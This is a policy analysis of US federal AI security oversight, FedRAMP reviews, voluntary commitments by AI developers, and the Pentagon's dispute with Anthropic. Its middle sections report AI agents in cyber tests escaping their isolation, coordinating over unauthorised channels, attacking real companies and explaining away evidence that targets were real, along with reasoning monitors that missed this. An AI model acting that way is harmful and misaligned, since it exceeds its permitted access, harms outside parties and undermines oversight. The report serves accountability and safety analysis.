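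GAO's work on AI duties points to the same weakness. In December 2023 it checked the lists of AI uses that a 2020 executive order required agencies to compile. Twenty of 23 agencies reported a total of about 1,200 uses, but only five gave complete information for every use. GAO's October 2026 survey found similar gaps in how Pentagon AI projects follow nonbinding tenets. Neither the binding order nor the nonbinding tenets seem to have ensured that the work was done.

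On November 18, 2026, GAO published another report, on "zero trust", a way of building networks that check every request separately, even those from a user or program already inside. Such a network would limit what a hijacked assistant could reach. GAO made 40 recommendations, including that the Department of Agriculture document how far its most important systems have progressed. All 40 are still open, but the report is less than three weeks old, too recent for this to show whether the agencies are willing to act.

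### Contractors who assess themselves

FISMA audits at least come from outside the office that runs the system. The Pentagon has relied much more on contractors' own word. A July 2019 report by its inspector general, an early check on ten contractors whose networks held controlled unclassified information, showed why Congress wanted something stronger. Firms bidding for such work had to state that they would apply the 110 controls in NIST SP 800-171, but the auditors found that contractors did not apply them consistently. The problems included logins without multifactor authentication, weak passwords and known flaws left unfixed.

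Ten firms are too few to give a failure rate for the whole defence industry, and the audit is seven years old. The problem may persist, however. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the suspension of outside assessments partly to companies' difficulty in meeting the existing standards. Contractors already had to meet those standards, and the assessments would only have checked whether they did.

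Outside assessment has weaknesses too, because assessors depend partly on what the company shows them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee over the company's cloud platform. According to ProPublica, prosecutors allege that she hid the platform's deficiencies from assessors and told others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government itself. An assessor who scans a system directly is harder to mislead than one who watches a demonstration, which may partly explain why repair deadlines have a better record than broader requirements.

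### Breaches and doubts after authorization

FedRAMP authorization also involves outside assessors, but it did not prevent one of the most serious breaches of government email. In 2023, hackers working for the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, a FedRAMP-authorized service, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had failed to retire, and a software flaw let them use it to open organisations' mailboxes. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that it had paid extra for. Because the key came from Microsoft's consumer business, an assessor could have missed the danger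 even after carefully reviewing the government service.

A long dispute over GCC High, a more protected product, concerns the quality of the review. The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers, starting with the email service. ProPublica's investigation, based on internal records and interviews, found that Microsoft never supplied the detail the reviewers wanted. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

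FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and examined other evidence. The team reviewed only two of the many services in GCC High, but it found fundamental problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, largely because several agencies already used it, but attached conditions and a warning to agencies.

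Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and that its products meet federal requirements. A former reviewer says the two assessment firms Microsoft hired had privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. ProPublica reports no break-in to GCC High, so the case is evidence of a weak review but not of any resulting harm.

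### Does compliance displace security?

OMB argued for repealing the software attestation on the grounds that paperwork crowds out real security work. The Microsoft review partly supports this argument. The first team argued about diagrams for more than three years, while the second examined other evidence and found serious problems within a few months. Microsoft's representative compared the requests for diagrams to a "rock fetching exercise". The Small Business Administration has written policies that staff apply inconsistently, which is also consistent with OMB's argument.

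But neither case shows that security staff would have done better work without the requirement. FedRAMP's reviewers wanted the diagrams because they needed to know whether data was encrypted, and one of them told the Justice Department that every look inside the system had uncovered an issue. The repair deadlines are stronger evidence against the charge, because agencies comply with them by fixing security flaws. The charge could still be partly right if agencies rushed to repair listed flaws and neglected others. Testing this would require data on how quickly agencies repaired unlisted flaws before and after the 2021 directive, which none of the three datasets includes.

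The usual reply is that the requirements are sound but poorly checked, which explains a good deal. Assessors who work for the company they assess have a reason to be lenient, and FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade. GSA maintains that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have the information to decide whether a cloud service is secure enough, not to make that decision itself. Many agencies lack the staff to do so, and it may be that no one checks the service thoroughly.

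Better checking would not have been enough for GCC High. Both teams recognised how little they knew about it, and the second put its doubts in writing. FedRAMP approved the product anyway because refusing it had become too disruptive. A check can stop an insecure product only if it happens before agencies depend on the product, or if they have an alternative.

### What carries over to frontier models

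ProPublica has since presented the GCC High case as a warning for federal AI adoption. ChatGPT is already widely available in government, so a reviewer who found a serious problem in a later model would face the same pressure that FedRAMP faced over GCC High. The evidence on repair deadlines also applies to AI, at least for the ordinary software around a model, such as the login page, the file-reading library and the connection to the case files.

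Users can also get around a rule about AI more easily than a rule about patches. Verizon found that 45% of employees now regularly use AI on their work devices, and that 67% of users do so through accounts that do not belong to their employer. If a long security review delays the approved chatbot, some caseworkers may paste case files into an unapproved one. Verizon's figures come from many kinds of organisations, so the shares in government could be quite different.

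The evidence is a weaker guide to the model's own behaviour. A scanner can establish whether a server runs the repaired version of a program, but a test of a chatbot only gives an estimate. Suppose the benefits agency plants hidden instructions in 300 letters and the chatbot ignores them all. Statisticians use a simple approximation for a test with no failures:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

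At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 200 different letters would have about an 87% chance that at least one worked, if the attempts were independent. Real attackers would also learn from their failures, which the test does not account for.

A fixed set of controls can also become inadequate as attackers improve. When GPT-6 Astra broke through the defences of AISI's Zero Energy network, they were the same defences an auditor could have approved when GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest attacker.

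CISA's catalogue avoids some of this problem because staff update it as attackers change their methods. A similar list of working attacks on AI models would need one adjustment, because CISA lists a flaw only when organisations have a fix or another effective way to reduce the danger, and a developer may have no reliable fix for a model that obeys hidden instructions. A binding deadline could still require agencies to cut an affected AI assistant's access to files and tools within a few days, and restore it once a new version had withstood the same attacks.

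## Do AI developers keep voluntary security commitments?

CISA can scan federal agencies' servers for unpatched flaws, but no outsider can scan the machines on which AI developers store model weights and run tests. Researchers who want to know whether developers keep their security commitments have therefore mostly had to rely on what the companies publish. In the summer of 2026, some developers' tests went badly wrong, and the companies' explanations revealed far more about their security than their policies had.

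### The 2023 promises to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The White House set up no way to check whether they did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses public documents to assess whether the companies kept their promises.

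The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two team members scored all 16 companies separately and agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as one to advance privacy.

The average score was 53%, with Apple lowest at 13% and OpenAI highest at 83%. Companies did far worse on protecting model weights, which had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the files. Eleven companies scored zero and none got all three points. Only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme. Wang and colleagues give the average for weight security as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results.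 The lower figure fits the individual scores, since three companies earned two points each and two others apparently earned one each, for 8 of 48 possible points.

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, and the company may still have guarded its weights well. Some signatories develop few models of their own, and others may have withheld details of their defences because these could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so a developer can evidently publish something about weight security without revealing much that would help a thief. The method can also inflate scores. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither got the points automatically.

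### Newer scorecards

Since then, many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all its rivals' best practices would have scored 54%.

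These percentages depend on demanding criteria, but the frameworks' wording is a problem by any standard. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute found that all four top companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges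 even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a lasting alternative.

The grades are an imprecise measure of security, though, because they also cover military use, whistleblower protection, and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

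These grades can miss incidents that outsiders don't know about. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its work with external testers, based on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. By then, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission during a training run. The graders could not have known this, and OpenAI's own leaders did not understand its significance until July.

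The research nonprofit FAR.AI tests models by attacking them instead of relying on documents. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tried to get four models to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a reusable method that worked on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field. The cost for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for cyber alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. FAR.AI found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

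FAR.AI's testing is much better evidence about a product than a published policy, but it covers only the product. In the month that GPT-5.6 Sol did so well in those tests, agents running on it copied private data from Hugging Face. FAR.AI had tested the version with its safeguards on, while OpenAI was running its own tests with fewer safeguards.

### Letting outsiders in

A developer can also invite reviewers to examine unpublished material. METR, the testing organisation, did three such reviews at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, on quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

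For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR far more access, including internal data and interviews with staff, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

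METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one that was uncomfortable for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. None of these reviews was about protecting model weights, but the same arrangement could work there, and secrecy would be easier to justify.

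### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI tests how well a model can attack computers, it leaves off some of the protections in customers' versions to measure the model's full ability. In July 2026 it was running such tests on several models, chiefly an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an unauthorised message board, and went looking for help with the test on other companies' systems. METR later found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

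OpenAI decided for itself where to apply its safeguards. Its automated monitors read models' reasoning during much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but they did not cover these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that, if they had, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The company also found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold.

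Staff missed warnings too. The team that saw an agent using the message board in late May did not tell the people who needed to know. When the agents' activity crashed an internal service on July 4, security staff blocked one route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, without realising that they had also wiped a message board. The agents had a new one by July 8.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. AI executives then pressed OpenAI for details, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company promised a technical report but gave no date.

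The report came out on August 26, alongside an analysis by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked the two outside groups to look only at July 7 to July 13 (Fortune, 2026). That left out the missed warning in May and the agents' last days inside OpenAI's own research systems, which ended when an alert went off on July 19.

OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights and paused part of the training of models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored in all training and testing where they can use tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI adopted these rules itself, before California sued it in November over the break-in, and it can change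 them.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company noticed records its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic disclosed it in September, after a wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

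| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
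| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's online application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The voluntary safeguard here was a network sealed off from the internet. Irregular, the testing company that built all four exercises for Anthropic, was supposed to keep them offline, and Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration left the connection open, and neither company noticed for months. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had switched off its product safeguards, and it later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence.

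Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide drive that began in April, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work and fewer accounts kept standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this drive, especially those run by outside partners. The company could have earned full marks on a scorecard that missed the evaluations, where its models were getting out.

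No outsider forced Anthropic to disclose the intrusions, and the two organisations it had managed to reach by July 30 had not detected them. But its first account, in July, was too favourable to its models, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

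Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new conditions. Partners are to cut tests off from the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model which targets are off limits, and monitor it in real time. Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Government testers can have the same problem. On August 4, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test for which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

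Anthropic's tests of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event also matter for OpenAI's new rules. Those monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The live blocking monitors caught it. Reading the reasoning of OpenAI's agents may have looked so effective because the agents had often written openly that they were attacking a real company.

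### The case for leaving it to the companies

Anthropic's review is probably the best argument that voluntary action works. The company searched for its own failures, told the victims, published a correction that made it look worse, and gave METR wide access to records and staff under an eight-week agreement. A legal duty to report breaches might not have produced any of this, since such duties usually begin when someone notices a breach.

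OpenAI also published its disclosure without citing a legal order, but this is weaker evidence because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and investigators might have traced the attack anyway. OpenAI's report was still candid about its mistakes, and Anthropic says the disclosure led it to conduct its own review.

Companies have also given defenders early access to their strongest models. Anthropic lets some partners use models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work, though no law requires it to. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, so early access could greatly help the people who maintain that software. How much it has helped is unclear without a count of the flaws they repaired in time. Anthropic also granted access before finishing some of the rules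 for it, and on August 31 was still developing security practices for partners that use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

The third advantage is speed. Anthropic published its conditions for testers 41 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The federal guidance on the same subject came in October and is itself voluntary, and Congress has yet to pass any of its bills. Anthropic can also enforce its conditions by withholding the unreleased model from testers that refuse them, but no one has similar power to make Anthropic keep its own commitments.

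### Reputation, purchasing or the threat of law

Stelling and colleagues cite research that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators, but the Safety Index shows little sign so far that published grades push companies to improve. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, one (Meta) got a better overall grade, four got worse ones and three stayed the same. The comparison is rough, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' transparency fell in 2025, after rising the year before, while documented AI incidents increased.

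Reputational pressure seems to work better after a visible failure. OpenAI's detailed report followed demands from other executives, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. But this pressure requires someone to find out about the failure, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Wang and colleagues found that the first companies to sign the White House commitments scored an average of 69%, compared with 45% for the second group. They suspect the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments, in which case signing changed little.

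Government purchasing has put little pressure on AI developers to improve security, since GSA announced its new agreement with OpenAI only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. FAR.AI has written a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that at least one developer already runs, and suggests that governments require it in public contracts. The benefits agency could include the standard in its tender now, and two of the four models FAR.AI tested would probably fail to meet it.

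A government customer can also lead developers to weaken their voluntary commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 as they sought defence work. Anthropic kept some limits, and it lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Companies may well adjust voluntary policies to suit a large buyer, but the changes depend on what the buyer asks for.

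The threat of regulation has the most visible effect, at least on what companies publish. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of these still lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a named person who can stop a release, and pledges to pause grew weaker over the same period. The US federal government has encouraged the companies to regulate themselves, so most of the legal pressure has come from American states and the EU.

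California's SB 53 makes large developers' own promises enforceable. It requires them to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Such a fine is small for a frontier developer. The law could also encourage vague promises, since it is hard to show that a company broke a promise only to "consider" a pause. A law can limit this vagueness by listing what a framework must contain, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does for the companies that sign it.

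## Who can be held to account under each approach?

California can fine a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but the fine would not help someone whose benefits file leaked from a government chatbot. If an attacker uploaded a letter with hidden instructions, the benefits agency's chatbot followed them, and thousands of files ended up for sale, several people would have to answer questions but few would face a penalty.

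The official who signed the authorization to operate answers to the agency head. If that official recorded the risk of hidden instructions and accepted it, they probably broke no rule. The agency head answers to the president and OMB, and must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days. The inspector general can investigate and publish findings but cannot order a fix. Congress can call the agency head to a hearing or cut the budget. The supplier answers to the agency under a contract, but the claimants are not parties to it.

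Claimants can sue the agency under the Privacy Act of 1974, but they must show that it acted intentionally or wilfully. The Supreme Court held in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that they can recover only financial losses, not compensation for distress. An agency that carelessly gave its chatbot too much access would probably avoid liability. A binding rule might help claimants a little, because ignoring a legal deadline looks more wilful than declining optional advice.

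| Who decides | Whom they answer to | What overseers can use | Where accountability fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Agency head | A signed acceptance of listed weaknesses | The official may accept any level of risk |
| Agency head | President, OMB, Congress | Yearly evaluations and incident notices | Auditors can only recommend changes |
| Supplier | The agency that buys | Contract terms and incident reports | Claimants cannot enforce the contract |
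| Developer in the voluntary review | The officials running the review | Confidential test results | Buyers and the public see nothing |
| Defense secretary excluding a supplier | President, Congress, courts | A written finding and notices to committees | Judges often defer on national security |

### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

In the voluntary review of frontier models, the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered", so outsiders would have trouble noticing if the agency missed a dangerous model or wrongly included a harmless one. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for the security company Finite State, argued that classified benchmarking and nondisclosure requirements would delay getting models to the people who defend networks, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*.

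David Sacks, the former White House adviser, addressed a different worry, that the review would slow every release. He wrote that it was meant only for models that bring "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and that companies could fit the 30 days into their other preparations. The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade group, praised the process as transparent. But outsiders cannot confirm that the threshold matches Sacks's description.

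Some overseers can see classified material. The congressional intelligence committees supervise the NSA, and the NSA's inspector general could check whether staff apply the threshold consistently. The public and the agencies that buy models are left out. The government could publish the number of models it tested and the names of participating developers without revealing the test questions, and it could give the results to cleared security officers at the agencies.

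### Waivers

Some public rules let one official waive them. The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, still prohibits improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, but the department's chief AI officer can now waive that or any other requirement in the directive. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the officer needs no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices. The officer also does not have to notify Congress or the public, and waivers have no expiry date.

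In its defence, the department says a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification that meets that test. A court might disagree with the officer, but only if someone first learned that the waiver existed.

In September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the same department, awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would enable the agency to monitor a million people. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would assess any use of AI under the contract against the directive, but the officer could waive the prohibition ICE would be checking compliance with.

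A waiver can have stricter limits than this. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence, requires agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy. They can waive that requirement for at most a year and must report the waiver to two senior White House advisers, according to Small Wars Journal. Someone outside the agency therefore learns of the waiver, though Congress and the public may not.

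NSPM-11 has weaker protections for individuals than the Biden-era policy it replaced. That policy came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, identified high-impact ones and set minimum practices for managing their risks. EPIC objects that the new memorandum has no such framework. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

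NSPM-11 bars unauthorized surveillance and makes commanders personally accountable for obeying that ban. It also orders a new governance policy that follows OMB's civilian rules where appropriate. Small Wars Journal calls the accountability language strong but finds no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty to enforce it. A commander who authorizes unlawful surveillance would therefore answer mainly to superiors who want AI adopted quickly.

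### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Secrecy and waivers are good reasons to prefer binding rules, but officials can also use binding powers to punish a company. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, CDT's Samir Jain was glad that it avoided compulsory licensing but warned the administration not to use it to punish companies "for political or other arbitrary reasons". The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its supply chain three months earlier, after a dispute over how the military could use the company's Claude models.

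Most of the facts here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

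Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that the law limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations and had questioned Claude's use in one of them. Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to that use.

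On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

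Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using its technology, though departments that depended on it had up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do business with the company, even unrelated business. The formal finding followed on March 3, based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before.

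The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the ruling that went against Anthropic.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk each law covers | An "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" covered technology |
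| Court and date | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), September 25 |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the exclusion | Mainly retaliation for public criticism | A contract dispute |
| Less drastic options | No evidence that the Pentagon considered them | A "clean break" was reasonable |
| Anthropic's right to respond | Before the decision | Afterwards was enough |

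In California, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, which is unlike an open argument over contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards required by Congress and the Pentagon's own regulations. Hegseth had sent congressional committees six identical letters that lacked the required discussion of less intrusive measures. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to provide the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company he was assessing.

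During the case, the government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. They also stopped relying on the claim that the company could interfere with a model already running on Pentagon systems, and argued instead that it might supply a poisoned update. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

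The D.C. Circuit majority read section 4713 more broadly. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges held that this could count as manipulating the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought its motives were irrelevant under this law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they also cited cases in which the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

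The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close". Lin thought nobody who feared sabotage would have written this. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a department determined to punish Anthropic for its views would not have pursued a deal after the company published them.

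Judges can reasonably disagree about motive, and the Pentagon's operational concern is serious. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will not refuse a lawful order, whatever the supplier's reasons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have dealt with it by not buying Claude. The designation also reached other companies' work for the department, and the case for that extra step is weaker. The D.C. Circuit answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatising, and that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

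The broad reading could also discourage suppliers from adding safeguards. According to National Law Review, the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay. A model that refuses to write malware might also qualify, because its developer trained it to refuse. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith.

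As of December 5, 2026, the California court's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation. Anthropic lost under section 4713, so the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The appeals ruling does not bar civilian agencies from using Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. There was no public sign of a decision on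 rehearing by December 5.

Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had taken a formal decision under a named law and had to produce its records. The California court blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic filed. The D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation and took more than six months to rule. A smaller supplier might not have lasted that long. A developer that delays a model after an informal request from the White House would find it even harder to sue, since it may have no written decision to challenge.

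### What a false promise costs a supplier

The government can also sue a supplier that misstates its security. Under the False Claims Act, it must show that the falsehood was knowing or reckless and that it mattered to the decision to pay. The ILC companies settled such a case for $13 million in November 2026. An earlier case, against the defence contractor MORSECORP, shows how much a signed score can matter. According to the Justice Department's March 2025 announcement, the company had reported a score of 104 out of 110 on the Pentagon's security controls. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and MORSECORP did not correct its report for almost a year. It agreed to pay $4.6 million.

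Without a reported score, the government would have had a harder case to prove. Prosecutors need a false statement or a broken contract term, because poor security alone is not fraud. Defence contractors still have to post scores, but civilian software producers no longer have to sign an attestation unless an agency asks for one. A producer that signs no attestation and has no security terms in its contract has made no promise that prosecutors could call false.

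An agency that keeps the form also keeps the threat of a lawsuit, and producers that lied on earlier forms can still be sued. Those producers may now argue that the form never mattered much to the government, since OMB dismissed the process as paperwork. Courts may reject that argument because the test is whether the form mattered to the buyer at the time.

Money recovered under the False Claims Act goes to the government and any whistleblower, not to the people whose files leaked. The Justice Department also influences which promises carry a real threat of enforcement. The title of Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen (2026), *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge*, indicates that contractors face similar exposure over the administration's rules on diversity programmes. They also face exposure over claims about a model's neutrality, but not over selling an easily hijacked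 model if they promised nothing about hijacking.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit does not depend on a promise to a federal buyer. Its allegations have not yet been tested in court. If the suit goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal records that OpenAI left out of its own report.

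The suit could also lead developers to publish less about their failures unless the law requires disclosure. OpenAI published a candid account of the warnings its staff missed, and a plaintiff could use such an account against it. But the threat of a suit gives developers a reason to monitor their tests properly, which OpenAI's voluntary policies had not ensured.

### Do overseers have the staff?

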